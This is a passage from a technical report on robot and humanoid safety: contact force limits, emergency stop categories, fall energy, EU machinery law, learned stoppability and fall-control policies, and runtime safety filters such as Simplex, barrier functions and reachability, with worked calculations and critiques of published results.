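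Ordinary wear also reduces the safety margin, but more slowly. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot that keeps a distance of 2.0 m when the basic calculation requires 1.90 m. When the calculation includes the day's conditions, which can include a heavier load, a slippery floor or a dirty sensor, the robot is 0.86 m too close. The paper proposes logging the measured distance minus the required distance throughout operation. A margin that shrinks from week to week is an early sign that a safeguard is failing, and it can be detected without anyone being in the aisle.

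### Building a gentler robot

In risk assessment, changes to the robot's body come before sensors and controllers, but every such change makes the robot less useful. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* reports that collaborative arms cost from 50% to over 100% more than conventional ones and are slower and less precise.

**Light limbs** help little when the robot carries a heavy load. Halving the arm's effective mass to 2 kg raises its permitted speed at the chest from 0.93 to 1.28 m/s when it is empty, but only from 0.49 to 0.51 m/s when it carries the 15 kg box, because most of the mass is then in the box. Smaller boxes would help more. With 5 kg loads the original arm could move at 0.65 m/s, but it would need three trips instead of one. DGUV's guide advises that large, angular and heavy workpieces don't suit this kind of shared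 work at all.

**Compliant joints** have a spring, and often a damper, between the motor and the limb, so that a person who is hit doesn't feel the full inertia of the motor and gears in the first instant. The spring makes the arm less accurate, because it sags under a load and wobbles when it stops. Software can imitate the effect of compliant joints. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi designed a controller that makes an arm respond as if it were lighter, and in simulation it allowed higher speeds within the limits. But DGUV's guide lets installers count a limit on force or speed during testing only if it is a safety function. They therefore can't count gentleness that comes from ordinary control software, and certainly shouldn't count any that a policy has learned.

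**Torque limits in hardware** restrict how hard the joints can turn. A designer can fit a smaller motor, a clutch that slips, or a circuit that caps the motor's current and that no software on the robot can adjust. This is the most valuable protection against a learned change, but a safe limit can be too low for the robot's job. Holding a 15 kg box takes 147 N, and arms that can do that can press down on a person at least as hard when they are empty. That exceeds the 140 N limit for a trapped chest and is more than twice the 65 N limit for a face, so a single fixed cap can't both permit the work and keep within the limits. A separate safety controller could instead weigh what the robot is holding and allow high torque only under load, but it would again depend on a sensor that can fail.

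A torque limit doesn't prevent fast blows. A hand pushing with only 40 N over half a metre gains 20 joules. With an effective mass of 4 kg, it would then be moving at 3.2 m/s, more than three times the speed limit for the chest. DGUV's guide therefore calls for safety functions that monitor force, speed and position. Designers can weaken a humanoid's arms much more freely than its legs, which need their strength to keep the robot upright.

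**Padding** spreads the force over more skin and adds some give. If a pad is as soft as the chest, the combined stiffness halves, and the permitted speed of the arm with its box rises from 0.49 to 0.70 m/s, as long as the pad is thick enough not to compress fully. ISO's *Robotics*, a committee draft, describes how to test shock-absorbing covers for service robots. Padding makes the robot bulkier, holds in heat and doesn't cushion the corner of the box. Zanella and colleagues suggest that doubling the area of contact lets a robot move twice as fast, but that can hold only while pressure is what limits the speed. DGUV's guide requires robots to stay within the force limit even for soft contact, because a broad blow can still overload deeper tissue or knock a person over.

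**A wheeled base** lets the robot brake and switch off without falling over, a hazard that none of these contact limits covers. Under the formula, a heavier base lowers the permitted speed only slightly, since even an infinitely heavy robot could touch a chest at 0.28 m/s. But a low base hits shins first, where the limit for an 85 kg mass is only 0.17 m/s, and wheels can't climb stairs and have trouble with high kerbs. In a warehouse with a level floor, legs seem to add too little to justify the extra danger.

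### Where the limits fail

The speeds in the table apply only if the robot has the correct weight for its load. If it treats a 15 kg box as an empty carton and moves at 0.93 m/s, the speed allowed for the bare arm, the force on a person's chest in a collision is about 530 N, nearly double the force limit. The robot can weigh each load through its joints before moving away from the shelf, and it should stay at the slowest speed if the weight differs from what was expected. Recording these weights also shows which boxes are regularly heavier than labelled, before anyone is hit.

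The limits offer even less protection against sharp objects. A blade that touches the breastbone over one square millimetre reaches the pressure limit for a brief blow at 2.4 N, roughly the weight of two small apples. A knife is more dangerous than this figure suggests, because the Mainz tests used a probe with rounded edges, and ISO/TS 15066 doesn't allow sharp shapes on the robot at all. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked whether it is acceptable for a weak, force-limited robot to handle a knife. An installer can answer that once for an arm that always holds the same tool, but the question comes up again each time a robot decides for itself to pick up something like a box cutter. The robot's safety limits therefore have to include a list of the things it may pick up.

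A robot can trap someone in many places in a warehouse aisle, and the rules on trapping are unclear. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (Kirschner et al., 2022) shows that the specification defines brief contact in two ways, by whether the body part can recoil and by how long the force lasts. Under the second definition, an assessor could apply the doubled force limit for brief contact to a trapped hand for the first half second. DGUV's guide calls for designs that confine any trapping to the hands and arms and give people a way to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes. A cleaner alone at night won't know where that switch is, so the robot has to let go by itself.

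In its guide, DGUV tells designers to use the layout to prevent contact with the head, and never to allow contact with the eyes or throat. That is feasible for an arm that works at table height. But a 1.7 m humanoid reaching for an upper shelf has its hands at head level, and a person crouching to pick something up lowers their head to the robot's knees. A robot that can't tell which part of the body it might hit has to assume it could hit the face. For the light research arm that Zanella and colleagues analysed, the top speed is 0.10 m/s if the arm might hit the face and trap the person, less than a tenth of its safe speed near a torso that is free to move.

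The Mainz study tested only adults, so its limits can't be reliably applied to children. Children are also shorter, so a box that crosses the aisle at an adult's chest may be level with a child's face, where the limit even for adults is 0.13 m/s, compared with 0.49 m/s at the chest. Where children could get in, the only defensible setting is for the robot to stop completely.

Blocked sensors undermine separation in a similar way, because a robot can't keep its distance from someone it hasn't detected. The box in its arms blocks part of its view, and the end of each rack hides a person until they are perhaps a metre away, which is too close. *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues, 2012), a paper from the US standards institute NIST, describes a laser tracking system extended to keep track of the areas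 it could not see. A cautiously designed robot treats such areas as occupied and passes blind corners at contact-safe speed. If it repeatedly makes emergency stops at the same corner, the sensors there are detecting people too late.

A fixed limit can reduce the harm from a learned fault such as the swinging habit. If a controller outside the policy had held every loaded arm to 0.49 m/s whenever someone might be near, a swing into the cleaner's chest would have stayed within the force limit. At 1.5 m/s, the same swing would produce about 850 N. DGUV's guide calls for new measurements after a program change. If the robot's program changes every night, the installer can instead measure the worst contacts that the fixed limits allow, and repeat the tests only when somebody changes the limits or the robot's body wears.

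## Stopping a robot that falls when its power is cut

The separation formula keeps people safe only if a robot is harmless once it has stopped. The warehouse robot is not, because it is dynamically stable, meaning that it stays upright only while it has power and is actively balancing. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, warns that a humanoid may be unsafe even with every joint braked and the power off, because engineers have to assume that a locked pose is unstable.

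### Stop categories

Engineers sort stops into three categories:

- a category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors at once
- a category 1 stop slows the machine under control and then cuts the power
- a category 2 stop slows the machine under control and keeps the power on

Standard Bots' *Safety* describes a typical category 1 stop, in which an arm slows down, loses power and locks its brakes. Brooks Automation's *E-Stop Stopping Time and Distance* describes a "soft" stop that leaves the power on so the robot's axes don't sag. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1.

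The main advantage of a category 0 stop, which cuts the power, is that it doesn't depend on software. Someone who presses the button because a robot is behaving strangely has little reason to trust its software to carry out a gentler stop. But a walking humanoid that loses power can't catch itself. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* notes that the fall can be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

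A category 1 stop needs a simple, fixed fallback controller that takes over and brings the robot to its minimum-risk condition. A category 2 stop leaves the robot standing and balancing, so it can still fall when the battery runs out.

Legged robots already on sale offer some of these choices. According to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, the four-legged robot Spot has one stop level that cuts power immediately and another that makes it try to stop and sit down before power is cut. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users of the four-legged RBQ to assume a stopping distance of up to about 1 m on flat ground, and possibly more on slopes. The RBQ's stop button is on its rear, out of reach of someone it is walking towards. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion Setting the Standard for Humanoid Robots*, Melonee Wise, then Agility Robotics' chief product officer, said the humanoid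 industry lacked even a basic red button that brings a robot to a stop.

### How hard the robot would fall

Suppose the robot topples like a rigid, uniform post of height $L = 1.7$ m and mass $m = 70$ kg, turning about its feet. Its centre of mass drops by half its height, which releases

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\, m g L \approx 580 \text{ J}.$$

A post turning about one end at angular speed $\omega$ has energy $\tfrac{1}{6} m L^2 \omega^2$. Setting the two equal gives the speed at which the top lands:

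$$v = \omega L = \sqrt{3 g L} \approx 7 \text{ m/s}.$$

The top of the post lands faster than an object dropped from the same height, which lands at 5.8 m/s. A robot whose joints go limp folds up as it falls, so its head would probably land more slowly than the top of the post.

The contact limits allow about 1.6 J in a brief blow to the chest, and the fall releases about 370 times as much. Much of that energy goes into the floor and the robot's own joints, but a person would have to receive less than 0.3% of it to stay within the limit. Someone standing half a metre away is hit when the robot has leaned 17 degrees and gained only about 26 J. That is still 16 times the chest limit, and the blow lands at head height. Someone crouching to pick something up could receive much more energy.

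Starting from a lean of 5 degrees, the post reaches the floor in about 1.2 s, so a person who needs half a second to react has about 0.7 s to get clear.

Prather and Keller suggest, purely as an illustration, keeping people out of a zone whose radius equals the robot's height, adjusted for its direction of travel. If the warehouse robot might topple at the end of a stop, this adds 1.7 m to the 1.5 m separation distance, and nobody could stay 3.2 m away while passing it in an aisle.

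### What European law requires

The European Union's machinery regulation (Annex III, section 1.2.4.3) requires an emergency stop to "stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". Cutting the power to a bolted-down arm usually meets both requirements. For the warehouse robot, cutting the power is the quickest way to stop a swinging arm, but it creates the risk of a fall. The clause also lets the stop device trigger protective movements where necessary, which seems to permit a balancing step or a crouch.

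Section 1.2.6 is harder to satisfy. It requires that losing power or the network connection not lead to a hazardous situation, and that no moving part or object held by the machine fall. Read literally, the rule forbids a humanoid to drop the box it is carrying if its battery fails in mid-stride. A small reserve battery would cover this simplest case. If the robot needs 1 kW for 5 s to get down safely, the reserve has to hold 5,000 J, roughly a tenth of what a phone battery stores. The reserve wouldn't help if the main computer or a motor's electronics failed.

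The regulation also exempts a mobile machine's travelling function from the section on stops and gives it separate braking rules. A maker could therefore argue that the emergency-stop clause covers a humanoid's arms and the braking rules cover its legs. That division makes sense for a forklift with a gripper, but a humanoid may use its arms to balance, so stopping them abruptly could make it fall.

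Prather and Keller find the same conflict in the standards. Most say a stop must not introduce new hazards, but a humanoid may need to take an extra step or swing an arm to stay upright, and either movement could hit someone. ISO is working on a standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

A fallback controller can't bring a robot to a safe stop from every position. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to predict when it can. The team includes Ding and Cui, who had been unable to grade the humanoid's own part of the stop in their light-curtain cell.

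For each state $x$, meaning the robot's pose and motion at one instant, they define

$$V(x) = \Pr(\text{the robot reaches its minimum-risk condition in time, without failing on the way} \mid x).$$

The robot fails if it falls, hits something it shouldn't, or bends a joint past its limit. A state is stoppable if $V(x)$ is at least some chosen threshold. The stoppable states form a safe set, from which the robot can still avoid harm. Each fallback controller has its own safe set, and a better controller would have a larger one.

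In the experiment, a Unitree G1 took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and put it down. Testing thousands of stops on the real robot would have been slow and destructive, so the team recorded its states and recreated them in a simulator. The fallback controller then tried to stand the simulated robot upright with its arms in a set position. If the robot fell or hit anything, the team labelled the starting state unsafe. An augmented-reality headset overlaid virtual obstacles on the real scene, so collisions with them happened only in simulation.

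Most states are easy to classify, so the team repeatedly took extra samples where the network made large errors. Trained on about 7,300 simulated states, this network recognised 87.9% of unsafe states, compared with 78.3% for a network trained on a similar number of evenly spaced samples. A network trained on 12,564 evenly spaced samples did slightly better, at 89.2%. The method therefore reduces the number of samples needed, but it doesn't recognise more unsafe states than even sampling can with enough data.

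On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of unstoppable states and 70.0% of stoppable ones. But the labels for these real states also came from simulated stops, so the figures measure how often the monitor agreed with the simulator. In most of the unsafe cases, the upper body hit something while the legs stood still, so the results are weak evidence about falls. The robot also needs power to hold its final stance, so switching it off afterwards remains untested.

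The friction results are more directly relevant to falling. When the team raised floor friction in simulation, recognition of unstoppable states dropped from 88.8% to 74.7%. According to the team, feet normally slip a little during hard braking, which uses up energy, but on a grippier floor they stick and the body tips over them. Laying rubber mats in a warehouse could cause this distribution shift.

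Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2. This doesn't follow, because a percentage of sampled states is not a failure rate per hour. Suppose the robot receives one stop command an hour and is in an unstoppable state 1 in 100 times. A monitor that misses 0.6% of such states would approve a stop that fails about once in 16,000 hours, about 60 times as often as SIL 2 allows for a function in continuous use.

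The 99% figure matches a separate SIL 2 band for safeguards needed no more than once a year, which may fail up to once in 100 demands, but that band does not cover a monitor that checks the robot throughout a shift. The monitor's SIL grade would also depend on how its hardware fails and how engineers developed its software, and the study measured neither. The setting that recognises 99.4% of unsafe states also raises false alarms in 38% of stoppable ones, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would get little work done.

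Prather and Keller doubt that hourly failure rates are a good way to measure balance, because whether a robot falls depends on what it is doing and what it is standing on. They would instead measure how often the robot stays balanced under stated conditions, but no standard test for this existed when they wrote in 2025.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that acts on such predictions. One network estimates the chance that a stop will succeed, and another estimates how close the robot is to falling. Both run continuously, so the controller can decide as soon as the stop command arrives. It attempts a standing stop only if both estimates were favourable in each of the last five readings. Otherwise it puts the joints into damping mode, in which they resist movement like shock absorbers, and lets the robot go down.

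In simulation, the robot stopped successfully in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts starting from poses taken from recordings of people. The success rate dropped noticeably at around 2 to 3 m/s. In a separate test on states like those used in training, the controller approved 31 of the 797 stops that failed (3.89%). It also rejected almost a tenth of the stops that would have worked, so the robot would have fallen unnecessarily. On the less familiar human poses, the controller still approved 18.5% of the failing stops when both estimates had to agree.

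Results on a real G1 varied with the movement that the stop interrupted. The stop failed 28 times out of 30 during the hardest of five test movements, and three times even during the one rated easiest. The team had not logged the robot's pose, so it inferred these failures from the networks' own estimates.

If a robot keeps learning, its fallback controller and monitor should stay frozen while its policy changes. A policy update can still make the robot enter states from which it can't be stopped safely more often, for instance if it learns to take corners faster. The maker can track how much of each shift the robot spends in such states and schedule practice stops when the aisle is empty. By the same arithmetic as for injuries, 30,000 practice stops without a failure would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 fail. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each making 20 practice stops a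 day, would complete 30,000 in a day and a half, but a single robot would need about four years.

### Falling more gently

When a robot can no longer stop while standing, it can at least control how it lands. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network to recognise an unavoidable fall and another to control it. They collected 81,920 sequences of a simulated G1 stumbling under pushes, slips, obstacles, sensor noise and delays. Their preferred fall detector raised a false alarm in 0.06% of stable states and gave 0.41 s of warning before impact. That is long enough for a robot to rearrange its limbs, but shorter than the half second a startled person needs to react.

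In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the trained response cut the peak contact force by 68.3% and the peak joint torque by 78.4% compared with a robot that kept running its walking policy until it hit the floor, which is a weak baseline. Compared with damping mode, it cut the force by about 59%. On the real G1, the team measured the peak impulse (force multiplied by the time it acts), which was 22.1% lower than with damping mode. Meng and colleagues say this matches their simulations, but it is a much smaller gain than the headline 68.3% and 78.4%.

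SafeFall protects the robot but does not account for bystanders. Its training penalised blows to the head and hands 1,000 times as heavily as blows to the shins and shoulders, because the head and hands are fragile and expensive. The robot learned to brace with its elbows and sometimes to turn its waist 180 degrees as it fell. In an aisle, either movement could hit a person who would otherwise have been out of reach. The system also works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground.

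When Meng and colleagues switched to a walking controller with a different gait, the landing behaviour still worked, but they had to retrain the fall detector. If a robot's gait changes as it keeps learning after delivery, its fall detector could become unreliable even though nothing in the detector is faulty. Early signs would be more false alarms during ordinary walking, or falls with less warning than before.

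### Staying down

A robot can still injure someone after it has fallen. Futurism describes footage of a Unitree G1 that lost its balance while performing for a crowd in China. A man who appeared to be its operator tried to catch it. Once on the ground, the robot thrashed its limbs and gave him a bloody nose.

Eren Chen, who shared the footage and claims to work for another robot company, Booster Robotics, blamed the training and said Unitree's policies learn to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall. Chen is an outsider and may work for a competitor, but the explanation is plausible because a policy rewarded only for getting up is not trained to keep the robot's legs still when someone is beside it.

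The robot should have stayed down, whatever the cause. Researchers often treat getting up as part of the same skill as falling, and *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) describes a single policy trained to prevent falls, soften impacts and recover promptly. Getting up automatically is convenient in a laboratory, but near people a simple circuit outside the policy should cut the motor power once the robot is lying still or has been on the floor for a second or two. The robot should get up only after someone has checked the area. European law already requires that releasing an emergency stop only permit a restart, not cause one. Staff also need to know that they should never follow their instinct to catch a falling robot.

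### Ways to get down

**Kneeling** is the best routine stop for a two-legged robot if it can balance on its knees and feet without power. It also lowers the centre of mass from 0.85 m to 0.5 m, which reduces the energy of a later fall from about 580 J to 340 J. But kneeling takes time. If it takes 2 s and the robot counts as dangerous until it is down, the separation formula adds 3.2 m for a person walking towards it. The robot also has to keep hold of the box while it kneels.

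**A controlled collapse** is quicker and works from more positions. The robot folds its knees and lets damped joints absorb some of the energy. This can still work after a power failure, because motors can provide some damping if a switch short-circuits their windings. Prather and Keller recommend a stance from which the robot would fall away from a nearby person if it lost power. That is good advice when one person is present, but in an aisle there may be someone on each side, and a robot that falls against a rack may knock boxes down.

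**A wheeled base** that stands without active balancing removes most of the problem, but it can still tip if it brakes too hard. A 70 kg robot on a base 0.6 m long, with its centre of mass 0.8 m above the floor, can slow down at up to 3.7 m/s² without tipping. Stopping from 1.5 m/s in half a second takes only 3 m/s². If the robot is holding the 15 kg box 1.5 m high and 0.4 m in front of its centre, the limit drops to 2.4 m/s² and the same stop tips it forward. It should therefore lower its load before travelling, and drive more slowly when it can't.

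Prather and Keller also mention airbags and overhead gantries. A gantry that holds the robot up makes sense while a maker tests a new fallback controller, but it would confine a working robot to one part of the building.

The right stop depends on what the robot is doing when the command arrives:

| Situation | Best response | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Standing or walking slowly | Finish the step, kneel, then cut the power | The software has to work for a few more seconds |
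| Past recovery | Collapse with damped joints | 70 kg still comes down |
| Lying on the floor | Cut the power at once | Someone has to lift the robot |
| Pressing on a person | Back away under power, then kneel | The robot may not detect the person |

A timer outside the policy should cut the power if the robot hasn't finished stopping within a few seconds. The robot may then fall, but a faulty controller can't keep the motors running indefinitely.

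### When the radio link drops

A wireless stop button lets someone halt the robot from a safe distance, but a robot that has lost its connection can't receive the command. Designers therefore have the button keep sending a message that everything is fine, and the robot stops when the messages cease. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* says that Spot turns off its motor power if an expected message doesn't arrive. The guide warns that an abrupt power cut makes Spot drop, and encourages developers to have it sit first. Since software version 3.3, Spot can run without this stop service.

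European law requires remote-controlled machines to stop automatically when no valid signal arrives within a specified time. If a robot waits half a second before treating the link as lost, it and a person approaching each other at 1.5 and 1.6 m/s come 1.55 m closer. But if it waits only a few milliseconds, it will stop whenever a metal rack blocks the signal, and staff who get tired of frequent stops may switch the automatic stop off. Frequent stops at the same place in an aisle point to poor radio coverage.

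China's 2026 humanoid standard requires a robot that loses its control link to enter a safe state, such as freezing or slowly lowering its arms, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). Freezing is reasonable for a robot standing on both feet but would make it fall in mid-stride, so the warehouse robot should put its foot down and then kneel, using only its onboard sensors and computers.

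## Overriding unsafe movements as they happen

Stopping interrupts the robot's work, and a two-legged robot may fall as it stops. Often a smaller correction would be enough, such as walking more slowly or tucking in an elbow. In the general approach, which engineers call runtime assurance, a small program that people can verify checks each movement proposed by a learned policy that nobody can fully verify, and substitutes another movement if necessary. The policy can keep changing because the program checks only the movements it proposes.

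Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, name two conditions for a safety check to override unsafe movements. The learned policy must be unable to bypass the check, and the robot must still have enough information, time and control to do something safe when the check finds a problem. A maker can meet the first condition by running the check on a separate computer between the policy and the motors. The second is harder to meet because it depends on where the robot and the people around it are at that moment.

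### Two controllers and a switch

The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s, partly so that engineers could replace control software while a machine kept running. It combines a complex controller that does the job well, a simple controller that people have verified, and a switch between them. In the warehouse robot, the complex controller would be the learned policy, and the simple one would be a fallback that slows the robot to a stop.

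The switch has to act while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose the robot walks towards a rack at 1.5 m/s, the simple controller needs 0.38 m to stop it, and the switch checks 50 times a second. The robot covers 3 cm between checks, so the switch must hand over control while at least 0.41 m remains.

Simplex either leaves the main controller in charge or replaces it completely, and a robot that stopped its task whenever somebody walked past would get little done. A safety filter instead changes the proposed command only as much as safety requires. Engineers have three main ways to build one.

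### Barrier functions

A control barrier function is a number, $h$, that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter enforces the condition

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that the designer chooses. The closer the robot gets to the edge, the more slowly $h$ may fall. Under this rule, $h$ can shrink no faster than the curve $e^{-\alpha t}$, which approaches zero but never reaches it. From all the commands that obey the rule, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy proposed. If the proposal already obeys the rule, it passes unchanged.

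Suppose the warehouse robot is walking at $v = 2$ m/s towards a cleaner who is standing still 2 m away. It can brake at up to $a = 2$ m/s² and should stay at least 0.5 m from people. A suitable barrier function is

$$h = d - 0.5 - \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the cleaner and the last term is the robot's shortest stopping distance, here 1 m. That gives $h = 0.5$ m, the distance the robot would have to spare if it braked fully now. If it brakes at a rate $b$, then $h$ changes at

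$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v + \frac{v}{a}\,b = -2 + b.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ per second, $h$ may fall no faster than 0.5 m/s, so the robot must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more. If the policy proposes 1 m/s², the filter raises it to 1.5 m/s², but a proposal of 1.8 m/s² passes through unchanged.

For a stationary obstacle, the rule becomes $b \ge a(1 - h/v)$. The required braking never exceeds $a$ while $h$ is positive, so the brakes can always supply it.

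Now let the cleaner walk towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. The gap closes at 3.6 m/s, and the same rule requires

$$b \ge 3.6 - 0.5 = 3.1 \text{ m/s}^2,$$

which is more than the brakes can supply. Even at full braking, the two meet after about 0.7 s with the robot still moving at 0.63 m/s, nearly twice the contact-safe speed for a robot carrying its box. The mathematics is sound, but it assumed that the cleaner would stand still.

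The designer can fix this by subtracting the distance a person could cover while the robot stops, as the separation formula does, but must then assume a maximum speed for people. At a distance of 2 m, the robot may travel at 2.4 m/s if the designer assumes people stand still, 1.3 m/s if they may walk towards it at 1.6 m/s, and 0.9 m/s if they may run at 3 m/s. The guarantee holds only if nobody moves faster than the designer assumed.

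*Can I join you?* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a group of humanoids, one of which a person steers remotely. The filter corrects only the autonomous robots. The paper calls it a safety intervention rather than a guarantee because the steered robot may move in ways the calculation did not allow for.

To build a barrier filter, engineers need a formula for $h$, the limits of the motors, and a model of how each command changes $h$. Running the filter takes little computation. In a recent trial on a Unitree G1, described in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), solving for 14 arm joints under 76 constraints took about half a millisecond on average. If the robot starts inside the safe set, the model is right and some command always satisfies the rule, the robot never leaves the set. The hard part is finding an $h$ for which such a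 command always exists.

### Reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the safe set, so that nobody has to guess a formula for it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the condition for a robot that acts in steps:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\ell(s)$ is the margin in state $s$, such as the distance to a rack, and is negative once the robot has failed. The function $f(s,a)$ gives the next state if the robot takes action $a$. $V(s)$ is therefore the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it takes the best possible actions from now on. A robot 0.8 m from a rack, moving towards it at 2 m/s and braking at 2 m/s², needs 1 m to stop. Its margin is still 0.8 m, but its $V$ is −0.2 m because it can no longer avoid hitting the rack.

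The filter lets the policy act while $V$ is well above zero. When $V$ gets close to zero, the filter instead takes the action with the highest $V$. Engineers can model a person as an opponent who always makes the worst move possible within an assumed top speed.

This method gives the largest possible safe set and the best action at every point in it, but engineers need to know the robot's full state, its exact dynamics and every state that counts as failure. The usual exact method also fills in a grid of states. With 100 values for each quantity, a simple vehicle described by two position coordinates and a heading needs a million cells. A G1 has 29 joints, each with an angle and a speed, so its grid would need $10^{116}$ cells. Sun and colleagues, who trained the monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can stop, also call exact computation impractical for such robots.

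Engineers can compute the exact solution for a simplified robot and add a margin, or train a neural network to approximate $V$. The approximation causes some failures even in an easy case. Nakamura and colleagues tested a simulated vehicle from 250 starting points where the exact controller could always avoid an obstacle. A learned controller given the exact state succeeded from 246 of them, and one given camera images succeeded from 240.

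### Predictive safety filters

The control engineers Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger developed a filter that looks for an escape plan at every step. It solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2$$

under the conditions that the planned movements obey the robot's dynamics, every state along the way is allowed, and the last state lies in a small set where a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. Only the first movement, $u_0$, has to resemble what the policy proposed. The rest of the plan is there to prove that the robot could still get to safety afterwards.

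The robot carries out the first movement and keeps the rest of the plan in memory. If the search finds no new plan at the next step, the robot follows the stored one, which already ends somewhere safe. This guarantees that once the robot has one valid plan, it always has either a new plan or the rest of an old one to follow.

The argument depends on an accurate model of the robot, a limit on how far the real robot can deviate from that model, and a safe final state. For the warehouse robot, that state could be standing still with both feet on the ground, which is safe only while the battery lasts. The plan must also account for everywhere people might go. A person walking at up to 1.6 m/s could be anywhere within 1.6 m of their starting point after one second, so in an aisle, stopping may be the only safe plan.

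Planning ahead takes more computation than a barrier filter. A one-second plan in steps of 20 ms requires 50 commands per joint, so 14 arm joints have 700 unknowns, where a barrier filter has 14. Legs make the computation even harder, because the equations change whenever a foot touches the ground. But the engineer doesn't have to invent a barrier function that covers every situation.

### Results on humanoids

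In *SPARK*, a toolkit for testing humanoid safety filters, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared five filters on a simulated G1. The robot had to reach target positions while avoiding floating spheres. A run succeeded if the robot got there within 200 steps without a collision, so some failures may have been slow runs rather than collisions. The table gives success rates with moving spheres.

| Task | Barrier function | Safe set algorithm | Sublevel safe set | Sliding mode | Potential field |
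|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body, fewer spheres | 88% | 98% | 100% | 98% | 95% |
| Whole body, more spheres | 85% | 78% | 85% | 47% | 57% |
| Arms only, fewer spheres | 55% | 88% | 90% | 95% | 63% |
| Arms only, more spheres | 48% | 82% | 80% | 95% | 42% |

The barrier filter limits how fast the robot can approach an obstacle, whatever the distance between them. The safe set algorithm acts only when the robot is too close to an obstacle, and then makes it back away at a minimum speed. The sublevel version makes the robot back away faster the further it has intruded. The sliding-mode filter corrects only the worst violation, and the potential field adds a push away from obstacles.

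No filter did best on every task. The sliding-mode filter succeeded in 95% of runs when only the arms moved, but in fewer than half when the whole body had to move among many spheres. A filter's success on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on another. The simulated robot slid as if on wheels, so the tests did not measure balance.

The team showed a real G1 robot moving its arms and waist away from a person's hands and returning to its task when the hands withdrew. It did this even while its own hand was following a circular path. An Apple Vision Pro headset tracked the person's hands, and a warehouse cannot expect a passing cleaner to wear one.

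### When the rules conflict

A humanoid filter has to enforce many constraints at once, and sometimes no command satisfies them all. In *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments*, Chen, Sun and Liu (2025) modelled the G1 as 19 separate volumes, which produced more than 200 constraints, and described three ways these can conflict.

A collision may be physically unavoidable, as when something moves towards a robot that is boxed in. The rules may also conflict. If an arm is too close to the shelves above and below it, one rule requires it to move up and the other down, although it could safely slide straight out. Or the rules may require a limb to retreat faster than its joints allow in that pose.

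When the simplest filter can't find a command that satisfies every safety rule, it lets the policy's original command through, which removes the protection when it is most needed. A better filter relaxes the rules. Many designs do this in a single calculation that weighs rule violations against progress on the task, but with the wrong weights the robot breaks the rules more than necessary to make progress.

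Chen and colleagues' projected safe set algorithm handles the two aims in separate steps. It first finds the smallest total relaxation that makes the rules satisfiable within the motors' limits, ignoring the task. It then picks the command closest to the policy's proposal under those relaxed rules. In eight simulated tasks, the algorithm broke the rules less than the single calculation did. The single calculation could match it only after the team tuned its weights for each task.

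Chen and colleagues also ran the method on a real G1 while an operator steered it to reach into a cabinet with both arms. They encouraged the operator to make risky movements, and the filter blocked several kinds, but they report no success rate for this demonstration. They say that once the filter has relaxed a rule, they can't guarantee any limit on how badly the robot will violate it.

They also gave every constraint equal weight. In an aisle, the robot could therefore move closer to a cleaner's head to avoid scraping a rack. They suggest heavier weights for critical constraints, but in a warehouse it seems better for the filter to relax every rule that protects boxes, racks and the robot itself before it relaxes any rule that protects a person.

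### A hardware trial in 2026

Liu and colleagues tested a barrier filter on a real G1 in front of two wall-mounted electrical switches. An operator in a virtual-reality headset moved the robot's arm to work one switch, then deliberately steered its tool towards the other. The filter had to keep the tool at least 5 cm from the wrong switch. In each 20 ms step, it let the tool close at most 35% of the remaining distance to that 5 cm limit.

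The operator worked the correct switch in 10 of 12 rounds, and the tool never touched the wrong one. In 11 rounds, the attempt to reach the wrong switch made the arm return automatically to its starting pose. The two incomplete rounds came after the operator had changed targets, and the operator blamed the single arm's limited reach.

The trial suggests that a barrier filter can run on a humanoid without stopping it from working, but it is much weaker evidence about safety near people. Twelve attempts without a contact show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 22% of such attempts would end in one. The switches didn't move, the robot stood still, and the team built the model of the scene once, before each set of six rounds. A filter that protects people has to update their positions continuously.

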